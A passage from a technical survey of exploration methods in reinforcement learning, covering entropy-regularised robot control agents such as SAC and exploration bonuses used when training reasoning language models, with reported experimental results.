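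The objective fails because it measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits in the true environment and ignores the agent's uncertainty about which environment that is. This result concerns the evidence from a single run of the final policy. A learner that can restart, as in the method of Hazan and colleagues, would probably discover where TEST leads while learning how the environment works, even though its final policy would avoid TEST.

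## Simulated robots: when action noise is enough and when it is not

Entropy-driven agents have been most successful on simulated robots. The agent reads the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and sets the force on each one, so an action is a list of numbers, six for a running cheetah and 21 for a humanoid. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard agent for these tasks, SAC, which aims to "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible".

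SAC repeats five steps:

1. In each state, a policy network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for every joint. The agent samples an action from these curves and squeezes it into the allowed range.
2. The agent stores each step and trains on the stored steps many times.
3. The critic moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ(Q(s′,a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)), where a′ is a fresh action from the current policy. The last term averages to τ times the entropy in the next state, so future entropy counts as reward.
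4. The policy moves as close to the Boltzmann policy for Q as its bell curves allow.
5. The temperature τ rises if the policy's average entropy is below a target and falls if it is above.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) later added the last step. Because only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, a temperature that suits one robot can work badly for another whose rewards are on a different scale. Setting a target entropy instead removes most of the need to tune the temperature.

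SAC's usual entropy target is −1 per joint. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because it depends on the width of the distribution. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, so the full range from −1 to 1 gives 0.69. A target of −1 corresponds to a width of 0.37, or about 18% of the range. This target stays fixed however much the agent has learned, whereas ERSAC's temperature falls as the agent's uncertainty shrinks.

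### Why shaped rewards make noise sufficient

Most robot benchmarks have *shaped* rewards, which give credit for partial progress. One two-legged walker, for example, gets 300 points for completing a course, spread evenly along the way. A random action that tips the body slightly forward therefore gets slightly more reward than one that doesn't. The critic learns this difference, the policy shifts toward the better action, and the next random actions start from a better gait. The agent can improve in small steps, so it never has to produce a long sequence of useful actions by chance.

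Noise does much worse without such guidance. Suppose a robot hand moves 1 cm per step, each time in a random direction. After 250 steps it is typically about 16 cm from where it started, because independent steps mostly cancel. A hand that kept going in one direction would have covered 250 cm. The random hand needs around 4,900 steps (70²) to stray 70 cm.

Shaping can also lead the agent into a dead end, and action noise is more likely to get it out when the detour is short. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) tested a simple case called Obstacle2D. The agent earns reward for getting closer to a goal behind a wall, and loses 200 points if it hits the wall. PPO, without an entropy bonus, settled in front of the wall, while SAC found its way past. The agent could move far enough in a single step to clear the end of the wall, so one unusual action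 was enough. It would not be enough for a detour that takes hundreds of coordinated steps.

### When entropy pays more than finishing

SAC counts entropy as reward, and the agent can get that reward without doing the task. Yu and colleagues show this with a chain of five states. Every step carries a penalty of 0.05 until the agent reaches the last state, which ends the episode. The action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of at least 0.8 move the agent right.

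At a temperature of 0.2, a uniformly random policy earns an entropy reward of 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, at every step. After the penalty of 0.05, it gains 0.09 for each step it stays in the chain. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth about 9, whereas the quickest route to the end loses at most 0.2. SAC with this fixed temperature made almost no progress in any of nine runs.

Yu and colleagues call this *reward inflation*. The agent receives the entropy reward before an episode ends but not afterwards, which encourages it to postpone the ending. The effect reverses when entropy is negative. For a robot with six joints at the usual entropy target, a temperature of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.2 per step, which can make ending early attractive. When Yu and colleagues removed the ending from the chain, so that every state gave the entropy reward, the problem disappeared.

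Two remedies solved the chain. SACZero subtracts the running average of the entropy reward. SACLite drops entropy from the critic's targets and keeps it only in the policy update, as in A3C. SAC with an adjustable temperature also solved the chain, but more slowly, because the temperature had to fall first.

The walker shows the same fault on a more natural task. The robot loses 100 points if it falls over, and the episode ends. After about a million training steps, SAC learned to do the splits, which kept the robot from falling and let it collect entropy rewards until the episode's 1,600-step time limit. The entropy reward had faded by about 1.2 million training steps, but SAC was still having trouble unlearning the splits at 2 million.

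On a broader set of tasks, SACLite matched or beat SAC almost everywhere. Their learning curves were nearly identical on four standard running tasks. SACLite did much better on three of eight tasks from another suite, and on robot-arm tasks that required pushing an object or picking it up and moving it. Yu and colleagues found little sign that the foresight of maximum-entropy learning helped, even though the arm tasks give no credit for partial progress and should therefore benefit from it most, as the four-room corridor did. Most of entropy's benefit seems to come from keeping the current action random.

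Robustness did not require the entropy reward either. In a small navigation task with an obstacle added after training, SAC averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. The best possible return without the obstacle was about 10.3.

### When the right action has to be precise

Inflation depends on episodes that end at different times, but Zhang and colleagues found that entropy can mislead an agent even when every episode has the same length. In their toy problem, the agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 twice. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the reward is 1 if the second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, the reward is always −1.

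An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and aims for zero. For a maximum-entropy agent with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the two states have these values:

- good: 0.99 × ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.603
- bad: 0.99 × ln(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.304

The ideal maximum-entropy policy would go to the bad state 57% of the time, because only a tenth of the actions in the good state are acceptable, while all actions in the bad state are equally tolerable. SAC did worse. Its policy was a single bell curve, which can't cover two separate halves well, so it centred on the wrong half and nearly every episode ended with the loss of 1. PPO learned to choose the good state.

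A temperature below about 0.87 would reverse the ranking, but Zhang and colleagues show that for any temperature there are rewards that recreate the trap. They also prove that adding extra states to any task with continuous actions can make the best maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the best ordinary policy. More data would not help, because the fault lies in the objective.

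The theorem covers tasks built to be misleading, so the experiments matter more for practice. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting its four rotor speeds, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC had learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor. All three tasks have moments when only a narrow range of actions avoids disaster. SAC did better on Obstacle2D, on balancing a two-link arm, and on a hopping robot, where a risky lean forward led to better gaits. Tuning the temperature automatically helped on some of the hard tasks but never made SAC outperform PPO.

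To check that entropy was responsible, the researchers trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy term. Near the edge of the track, this critic gave higher values to braking and steering back, the actions PPO also chose, while SAC's critic gave higher values to actions that took the vehicle further off course. A version of SAC that switched to the second critic wherever the two disagreed strongly performed much better on the vehicle and the quadrotor. This is good evidence that entropy caused the failure, though the researchers say the fix would not scale to robots with many joints.

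### Adding information gain to the Boltzmann policy

Removing entropy from the critic prevents these distortions but gives the agent no sense of direction. *MaxInfoRL* keeps SAC's machinery and adds a measure of what the agent would learn:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/τ + I(s,a))

I is the expected information gain about the robot's dynamics and rewards. To estimate it, the agent trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward, then sums ln(1 + d²/σ²) over all the predicted numbers, where d is the spread of the ensemble's predictions and σ is the assumed noise, set to 0.001. A spread of 0.01 in one coordinate adds 4.6 to the sum, a spread of 0.001 adds 0.69, and a spread of 0.0001 adds 0.01. The critic's targets also include future information gain, so the agent can go through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones.

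SAC can use the same entropy target on every robot, but information gain has no natural target because the amount left to learn keeps changing. MaxInfoRL instead compares the current policy with a slowly updated copy of that policy. It raises the weight on information gain if the current policy would gain less information than the copy, and lowers the weight otherwise.

The clearest comparison with SAC uses three tasks (swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and walking) and penalises each action in proportion to its size. Doing nothing is then a local optimum, much as moving left is on DeepSea. SAC struggled, especially with the pole and the walker, while the version with information gain did best on all three. On the pendulum, that version covered the range of angles and speeds much faster than SAC and had effectively solved the task within 10,000 steps.

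Two of the competing agents also rewarded information gain but weighted it differently. One added a normalised bonus at a fixed weight. The other adjusted the weight to protect the task reward, and the weight soon dropped to almost zero. Both did poorly, so rewarding information gain is not enough if the agent weights it badly. Agents that spent the first quarter of training on exploration alone did better than these two, but the researchers had chosen the length of that phase by hand.

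On a simulated humanoid, the new agent beat SAC overall at walking and running. It learned to stand slightly later than SAC, but standing still requires almost no exploration. When a bonus based on random network distillation (RND) replaced information gain, the agent still did much better than SAC on the tasks tested, though worse than with information gain.

The researchers also tried a simpler agent that sometimes followed a separate policy trained only to gain information. On the pendulum, this agent did better when it stayed with one policy for 32 steps than when it could switch at every step. Staying with one policy helps here for the same reason it helps Bootstrapped DQN.

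Training the ensemble takes extra time. In one implementation, 100,000 steps took 39 minutes instead of 17, and in a faster one they took 7.3 minutes instead of 5.6. The proof that regret grows more slowly than time covers only a simplified ε-greedy version on one-step problems.

### Optimism in a learned model

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, proved a stronger guarantee for an agent that plans with a learned model of the robot. Many such agents plan with their best guess of how the robot moves and rely on an entropy bonus to explore. SOMBRL also uses the best guess, but it adds a reward bonus. The planned return is the sum over the episode of

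r(s,a) + λ · σ(s,a)

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state and λ is a weight. With λ = 0 the agent ignores its uncertainty, and with a very large λ it only explores.

The bonus works because the model's errors can mislead the agent only where the model is uncertain. For a large enough λ, every policy's planned return is therefore at least as high as its true return. This makes the agent optimistic without searching through all the models that fit its data. The most efficient earlier method for that search gives the planner one imaginary control for each state variable, so a humanoid with 21 joint forces and 67 state variables would have 88 controls.

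Regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(3/2) √N, where Γ measures how hard the robot's dynamics are to learn. For many smooth systems Γ grows only as a power of log N, so average regret per episode falls towards zero. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, the noise is known and a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model of smooth functions) can represent the dynamics. A neural network may not estimate its uncertainty well enough for the guarantee to hold. The method still worked on a real radio-controlled car, which learned a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 trials, and it ran on tasks with images as input.

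### Three faults in deep uncertainty estimates

SOMBRL and MaxInfoRL both rely on networks to estimate their own uncertainty. Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied how such estimates fail for uncertainty about long-term value, and designed DEVOTE to address the faults they found. DEVOTE uses fixed random priors like those that help Bootstrapped DQN on DeepSea. A second network learns to cancel the prior wherever the agent has data, so any remaining prior indicates that the agent is in unfamiliar states.

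The usual random priors vary almost linearly, so cancelling them at a few data points also cancels them in the gaps, and uncertainty collapses where there is no data. DEVOTE instead builds its priors from 1,024 cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets. A *length scale* sets how quickly the prior varies. Two values of the prior have a correlation of 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and only 0.01 at three, so fitting the prior in one place gives almost no information about its values far away.

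Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of the points along one input. They measured how often the uncertainty estimate was higher for a badly predicted point in the gap than for an ordinary point, where guessing scores 0.5. The cosine priors scored 0.844, the usual random priors 0.749 and a plain ensemble 0.734. However, the plain ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with its actual error, at 0.30 against 0.18 for the cosine priors. The cosine priors are therefore better for recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is mostly what exploration needs, than for estimating how wrong a prediction will be.

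**Priors leak into the value targets.** With a prior g added to the value network, ordinary Bellman updates train the learned part as if the reward were

r + γ g(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

If g is 0.6 at one step and −0.3 at the next, a reward of zero becomes about −0.9. VBE creates such rewards on purpose and keeps them separate from the task reward. In a standard value network, they add noise to the task reward, and bootstrapping spreads that noise to other states.

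DEVOTE therefore keeps task value and future novelty in separate networks. A third network learns to cancel the prior, and the novelty network adds up what remains of it along the path ahead. To test this, the researchers froze a cart-pole balancing policy and compared each method's values with the returns from running it. Using separate networks gave more accurate values, and the resulting uncertainty better indicated unfamiliar states and errors. On the cheetah, the uncertainty measures improved only when the length scale was at least 2.5.

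DEVOTE also sums the absolute values of the remainders. If it kept their signs, a remainder of +0.5 at one unfamiliar step and −0.5 at the next would nearly cancel, and the path would look well known.

**The networks stop adapting.** As the novelty moves elsewhere, the exploring policy stalls unless DEVOTE regularly resets that policy and the novelty network partway to random weights. Without resets in a U-shaped maze, more and more of the policy's units went nearly silent, and the agent stayed in the first corridor. Stronger resets led to wider exploration. But silent units can't be the whole explanation, because a moderate reset almost eliminated them and the agent still explored too little. DEVOTE doesn't reset the task-value network, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the reward.

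### Five environments, five methods

DEVOTE's main comparison covered five agents in five environments, with five runs of each agent per environment. All five used the same SAC-style learner, which kept entropy in the policy update but left it out of the critic's targets, as Yu and colleagues recommend. The plain SAC agent explored only through this action entropy. The other four each added one of RND, Thompson sampling with an ensemble of complete agents, SOMBRL's model uncertainty, or DEVOTE's value bonus.

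Three of the environments had no reward, so the measure was coverage, the share of positions or speeds that the agent had reached at least once. They were a 50-row DeepSea grid, a spiral maze and the running cheetah. The other two combined a shaped reward with a distant goal:

- **Ant maze.** A four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the straight path. Reaching the goal pays 2,500 once.
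- **Pick and place.** A robot arm holds a cube and earns reward for lifting it, up to a height of 15 cm. The goal is about 70 cm from the starting point, and nothing in the lifting reward points towards it. Placing the cube there pays 1,250 once, while holding it up for a whole episode pays at most 250.

In both tasks the agent learns a useful skill from the shaped reward, which then stops helping. The table gives coverage for the first three environments and mainly return for the last two.

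| Agent | DeepSea | Spiral maze | Cheetah | Ant maze | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | poor | poor | poor | goal not solved | below DEVOTE |
| RND | better than SAC | failed | better than SAC | goal solved, full coverage | below DEVOTE, with less coverage than SAC |
| Thompson sampling | little gain over SAC | good | little gain over SAC | goal not solved | below DEVOTE |
| SOMBRL | better than SAC | better than SAC | better than SAC | goal not solved | below DEVOTE |
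| DEVOTE | level with the best | best | best | best | best |

With action noise alone, agents explored little in any of the three environments without rewards. Most of the bonuses were unreliable too. RND solved the ant maze, but with the robot arm it explored less than the agent with no bonus. Thompson sampling did well in the spiral maze but added little on DeepSea or the cheetah. SOMBRL was the most consistent of the older methods. It improved on SAC in all three environments without rewards but did not solve the ant maze.

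DEVOTE and RND both measure novelty by the error left after training against a fixed random network, but DEVOTE uses several better-shaped priors and resets the networks that pursue novelty. Since both methods reward novelty, DEVOTE's advantage in the spiral maze suggests that its uncertainty estimate is better.

The researchers also removed DEVOTE's components one at a time in the three environments without rewards. Training the networks on separate targets helped in all three. The cosine priors mattered little on DeepSea, where each cell has its own input unit, so almost any random prior gives different outputs for different cells. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the edge of the explored region keeps moving. On the cheetah, the priors and separate targets mattered more than the resets.

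DEVOTE's agent does not learn its length scale. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it for each environment from four candidates after a preliminary test. A length scale of 1 was best in the spiral maze and 7.5 on the cheetah, probably because a rapidly varying prior is hard to cancel when the state has 17 dimensions. The older methods kept standard random priors, and SOMBRL's bonus trained a SAC agent on real steps, whereas the original SOMBRL used simulated ones. Some of DEVOTE's lead may therefore come from tuning and from this change to SOMBRL. A new robot would need its own test to choose the length scale. The method has also run only on direct measurements of the robot's state so far. Camera images may be harder to use, because the distance between two images is a much poorer guide to how different two situations are.

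## Language models trained to reason: entropy over words and bonuses over solutions

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and an episode is one complete answer. In the training that produces reasoning models, a program usually checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The steps before the final answer earn no reward, and there can be many of them. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one family of open models averages more than 10,000 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

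In theory, writing a solution token by token is a much harder exploration problem than DeepSea. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, chooses each token from 152,064 options. A uniformly random policy would write any particular 1,000-token solution about once in 10^5182 attempts, compared with once in 10^15 for the path through a 50-row DeepSea grid.

Pretraining removes most of this difficulty, because a model that has learned to predict human text concentrates on a few sensible continuations at each step. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that on average fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens have a probability above one in a million. Some of the resulting answers are correct before any reinforcement learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Count Counts* that a version of the model specialised in mathematics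 got 4.4% of its attempts right on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets this advantage. If 2 answers out of 8 are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

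If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, just as the gradient vanishes in the long chain. A question that the model solves 4.4% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 30% of groups. A question that it solves once in 100,000 attempts produces one in about one group out of 12,500. He and colleagues drop the questions that the base model never solves, along with those it always solves, so they train on questions where ordinary sampling already finds the reward.

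### How training narrows the model

A language model trained to reason can stop varying its answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes *entropy collapse* as a large fall in the model's entropy during training, which concentrates probability on a small set of tokens. Some fall is normal, because a model that has learned to solve a problem should be more confident. It becomes a problem when entropy drops sharply before the model has found good methods.

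GRPO encourages this because it gives credit per answer. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) work out the effect in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*. Suppose 8 answers out of 16 are correct, 7 by algebra and 1 by geometry. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1, so algebra gets a total push of 7 and geometry a push of 1. The next group will probably contain even more algebra, although both methods earn the same reward. This agrees with the finding in *Revisiting Entropy* that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse.

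Ordinary training settings also affect entropy. A lower *sampling temperature* sharpens the model's probabilities when it writes, which makes its answers more alike. When He and colleagues trained with a sampling temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, entropy started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning later stalled. Training repeatedly on the same batch of answers sped up the collapse, while larger batches and groups made little difference.

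PPO uses clipping to limit how much each update changes a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% stops receiving a push once it reaches 1.2%, so rare tokens can gain very little at a time. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Suitable limits can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus. But *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that loosening the limit on increases prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later.

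### A bonus spread over 152,064 tokens

Applying the entropy bonus from A3C and PPO at every token raises the probability of any token that is more surprising than average in its context, whether or not it leads to a correct answer. This does little harm with four joystick moves, but a language model has an enormous number of wrong tokens to choose from. Entropy would be highest, at 11.9 nats, if all 152,064 tokens were equally likely, whereas the target that He and colleagues used in training was 0.2.

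An entropy bonus can reward stray tokens as much as genuine choices. Suppose the model is certain of each next token, and the bonus moves 0.1% of the probability evenly onto the rest of the vocabulary. Entropy rises by only 0.02 nats per token, but over 8,000 tokens only about one answer in 3,000 would contain no stray token. A model that made one genuine 50/50 choice every 35 tokens, with no stray tokens, would have the same average entropy and receive the same bonus.

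Hu and colleagues tested entropy bonuses on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Without a bonus, the model got 57.9% of its attempts right on the 2024 AIME. A bonus over the full vocabulary lowered this to 53.2%, while a bonus restricted to the likely tokens gave 58.1%, so the unlikely tokens seem to have caused the drop. The restricted bonus was barely better than no bonus, so this experiment gives little reason to use one.

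The weight on the bonus is also hard to set. According to Jin and colleagues, Cui and co-workers (2025) found that small weights barely controlled entropy, a large one made it grow rapidly, and one that kept it steady gave results no better than the baselines. In a run by Hu and colleagues, a weight of 0.05 drove the policy to an almost uniform distribution. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem in a small project, where a search agent's entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two.

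The same fixed weight can help one model and ruin another. Jin and colleagues used 0.001 throughout. They report some results as *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. In their coin task, the model has to choose how many of each of four kinds of coin to use to reach a target value.

| Test | Model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
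|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coverage | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 41.1% |
| Coin task, correct attempts | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Coin task, correct attempts | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Coin task, correct attempts | Qwen3-0.6B | 98.4% | 0.02% |
| Predicting what code does, correct attempts | Phi-3.5-mini | 75.2% | 74.6% |

The gain in mathematics is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. The collapse of Qwen3-0.6B is far too large to be noise.

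He and colleagues adjust the weight automatically, much as SAC does. It starts at zero, rises by 0.005 whenever entropy is below a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.005 whenever it is above. The bonus is active only when entropy is at or below the target. This kept entropy from falling much below 0.2, and test scores rose steadily. Hu and colleagues retrained three models with this method. The general Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.4%, against 41.2% with plain GRPO, the mathematics version scored 48.0% against 45.0%, and the reasoning model scored 63.5% against 62.5%. The method works better than a fixed weight, but it does not dependably improve on plain GRPO.

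Other methods leave out the bonus and limit the updates that reduce entropy most. Cui and co-workers found that these are updates to tokens that are already likely and have a high advantage. The method's *Recipe* page in verl, an open-source training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that such limits over-penalise some tokens that are useful for exploration.

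The method can also fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a version called Clip-Cov had the best average of the methods compared on a 3-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit. Almost every answer was then wrong, so few updates carried a reward signal that could have helped the model recover. Another method in the comparison drove entropy close to zero early and still scored 71.0% on a mathematics test where the best method scored 77.2%. A model's overall entropy is therefore a poor guide to how well it reasons.

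Some results are more clearly positive. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy-based term to the advantage and reports better performance on complex reasoning tasks. The term changes how much credit a sampled answer gets, so it does not directly raise the probability of thousands of tokens that the model never wrote.

Hu and colleagues apply randomness to the whole answer instead of to each token. During training, half of each group gets a prompt with a random number from 1 to 10 added as a "seed". The objective mildly rewards entropy when there is no seed and penalises it when there is one, so the model should learn a different, confident way of answering for each seed. This resembles Bootstrapped DQN, which picks one value network and follows it for a whole episode, but the seeds do not represent the model's uncertainty.

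The method averaged 66.0% on the reasoning model, against 62.5% for GRPO. On the general Qwen2.5-7B the two scored almost the same, 41.4% and 41.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the general model produced too few valid lines of reasoning to choose among. They did not test a version with the same seed in every prompt, so it is unclear how much the variety of seeds contributes.

### Crediting sequences the model underrates

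Researchers knew about the weakness of entropy bonuses in writing sequences well before large language models. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards* (Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans, 2016) trained a small network from scratch on tasks such as reversing a sequence and adding two numbers. The network moved a pointer over the input and wrote the output one character at a time. It earned 1 point for each correct character, and lost half a point and ended the episode if it wrote a wrong one. It received only the total, at the end of the episode.

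Each method was run 60 times per task with different learning rates, gradient limits and random starts. On addition, an agent with an entropy bonus succeeded in 1.6% of runs at a temperature of 0.01 and in none at 0.005 or 0.1. The useful range was narrow even on copying, the simplest task, where the agent succeeded in 90% of runs at 0.01 and 3.3% at 0.1.

Their alternative, UREX, starts from the fact that the best maximum-entropy policy gives each sequence a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). A sequence is *under-appreciated* if the current policy gives it much less than that. The agent samples ten sequences for each input and weights each by

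w = exp(reward/τ) / π(sequence)

It scales the weights to sum to one, multiplies them by τ, and adds them to the ordinary policy-gradient update. If two sequences earn the same reward but have probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, the rarer one gets 100 times the weight when it appears. The more common one appears 100 times as often, so over many samples both get about the same total push. GRPO would instead give the more common one 100 times as much total push.

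UREX solved addition in 30% of the 60 runs. With each method's best settings, UREX succeeded in all five restarts, the entropy bonus in one, and Q-learning in none. Five of the trained networks added 2,000-digit numbers without an observed mistake, though their training inputs had at most 33 characters.

UREX is more directed than an entropy bonus, but it does not measure uncertainty. It can only reinforce sequences the agent has already sampled, and it depends on their rewards. The tasks also made exploration easier, since training began with short inputs and the total reward included credit for each correct character. The result is good evidence that protecting rare successes matters, but weaker evidence about finding a first success.

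### MERCI: counting reasoning states

Zhang and colleagues go further with MERCI, a method that estimates what the model has and has not tried. When a language model adds a token to its text, the next state is certain, so the model does not have to learn where its actions lead. The only remaining epistemic uncertainty is about reward, and MERCI uses a state's novelty as a proxy for it.

MERCI needs counts, but a model almost never writes the same long text twice. It gets around this in the following way, and then turns the counts into a bonus:

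1. **Count with coin flips.** For every token in an answer, MERCI tosses 20 fair coins and records each as +1 or −1. A separate copy of the language model, with a small added network, learns to predict the tosses from its internal representation of the text so far. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so the best output for a state visited n times is the average of its n tosses. The square of that average is 1/n in expectation, and the mean over 20 coins gives a usable estimate. Similar states have similar representations, so they share counts.
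2. **Filter the tokens.** In mathematics, MERCI keeps the 30% of tokens in each answer with the highest novelty. It then discards isolated ones, so that only runs of neighbouring novel tokens remain. Finally it removes material that has nothing to do with solving the problem, such as pointless code, repetition and strange characters.
3. **Sum the variances.** MERCI adds up the 1/n estimates for the remaining tokens, divides by the length of the answer and takes the square root.
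4. **Compare within the group.** It subtracts the group's average bonus and divides by the standard deviation. Answers with below-average novelty get zero.
5. **Add and cap.** It multiplies the result by a weight of at most 0.4, which fades during training, and adds it to the answer's advantage. The bonus can raise a positive advantage by at most half and shrink a negative one by at most half.

Adding variances in the third step avoids the overestimate that reward bonuses produced in the four-room corridor. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, each with a variance of 0.01, adding standard deviations would give 100, while adding variances and taking the square root gives about 3.2. Dividing the summed variance by the length before taking the root reduces this to 0.1, so an answer does not get a larger bonus just for being long.

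The cap prevents the bonus from overriding the reward. In the group with 2 correct answers out of 8, a bonus of 0.6 raises the advantage of a novel correct answer from 1.73 to 2.33. The same bonus would raise the advantage of a novel wrong answer from −0.58 to just above zero, but the cap limits it to −0.29. The model still learns to avoid the wrong answer, but only half as strongly.

Zhang and colleagues trained the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B with and without MERCI. They used GRPO and DAPO, a variant that loosens the upper clip and skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. The table gives coverage in per cent, with 256 attempts per question on AIME, 8 on College Math and 16 on the others.

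| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO + MERCI | DAPO | DAPO + MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Minerva | 50.4 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| MATH500 | 88.6 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.7 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| College Math | 44.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 50.2 |

The largest gains in coverage are on AIME, but each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain on the 2025 test is three problems. On Minerva and MATH500, which are much larger, coverage fell slightly. The rise in the share of correct attempts is more convincing because it occurred on all six benchmarks with both algorithms. The average rose from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO. The tables don't include variation between training runs, so gains of this size are promising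 but uncertain.

In MERCI, the hand-designed filter for irrelevant material mattered more than the statistical refinement of the bonus. Adding standard deviations instead of variances lowered the average share of correct attempts only from 42.2% to 41.9%, while removing the filter lowered it to 38.9%, worse than GRPO with no bonus. Unusual characters and needless code are novel to the counting network but don't bring the model closer to an answer, much like the noisy television that held a curious agent's attention.

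### A bonus that cancels out

Researchers have also added exploration bonuses to training on human preferences, where no program can check the answer. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then maximises this score minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The best policy is

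π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer, r its score and Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the reference model rarely writes stays rare unless its score is high, so the model may never collect the comparison that would reveal a good one.

Several earlier methods try to fix this by making the reward model optimistic. They train it both to fit the comparisons and to raise the highest value that any policy could achieve under the KL penalty. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with the usual penalty the second objective has no effect on the resulting policy.

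The highest achievable value is β log E exp(r/β), where E averages over the reference model's answers. If the reward model adds 5 to the score of every answer to a question, this value rises by 5. The fit to the comparisons doesn't change, because it depends only on differences between scores. The policy doesn't change either, because its normalising constant Z absorbs the shift. Raising every score equally can therefore satisfy the bonus completely without making the policy more likely to give any untried answer.

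This formula matches the form of the certainty-equivalent value that solved Problem 1, but it averages over the answers a model might write instead of the agent's beliefs about an unknown payoff. It contains no epistemic uncertainty, so it cannot produce optimism about what the agent does not know.

With some other penalties, the bonus does move the policy, but back towards the reference model, because it most strongly favours answers that model already writes often. The General Exploratory Bonus adds a correction to the reward, based on the reference model's probabilities, so that the bonus favours rarely written answers more. Li and colleagues report better results on alignment tasks than training without a bonus, across several penalties and models, and their best version beat several earlier bonuses.

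However, their theory measures how rare an answer is by how often all past policies would have written it, while in practice they use the reference model's probabilities. Those probabilities do not change as comparisons come in, so an answer that the model has tried a hundred times can still count as unexplored. A count bonus would by then have shrunk to a tenth of its original size.

### New solutions or preserved variety

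A novelty bonus could raise scores by leading the model to solutions it could not find before, or by keeping it from forgetting solutions it already had. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation.

Reinforcement learning often reduces coverage even as it improves single attempts. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B had an average coverage of 44.9% on four mathematics benchmarks before training and 38.1% after GRPO. Their method, ExPPO, compares how surprising each answer is with the rest of its group and changes its credit by at most 20% before rescaling. Rare correct answers gain credit when few answers are correct, and common correct answers lose some when most are. Coverage after training with ExPPO was 46.1%, just above the untrained model, so most of its eight-point advantage over GRPO is coverage that GRPO lost.

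The same pattern appears when Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write database queries. In a test on databases unlike those in training, the untrained model found a correct query within 16 attempts for 94.6% of questions. The figure was 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

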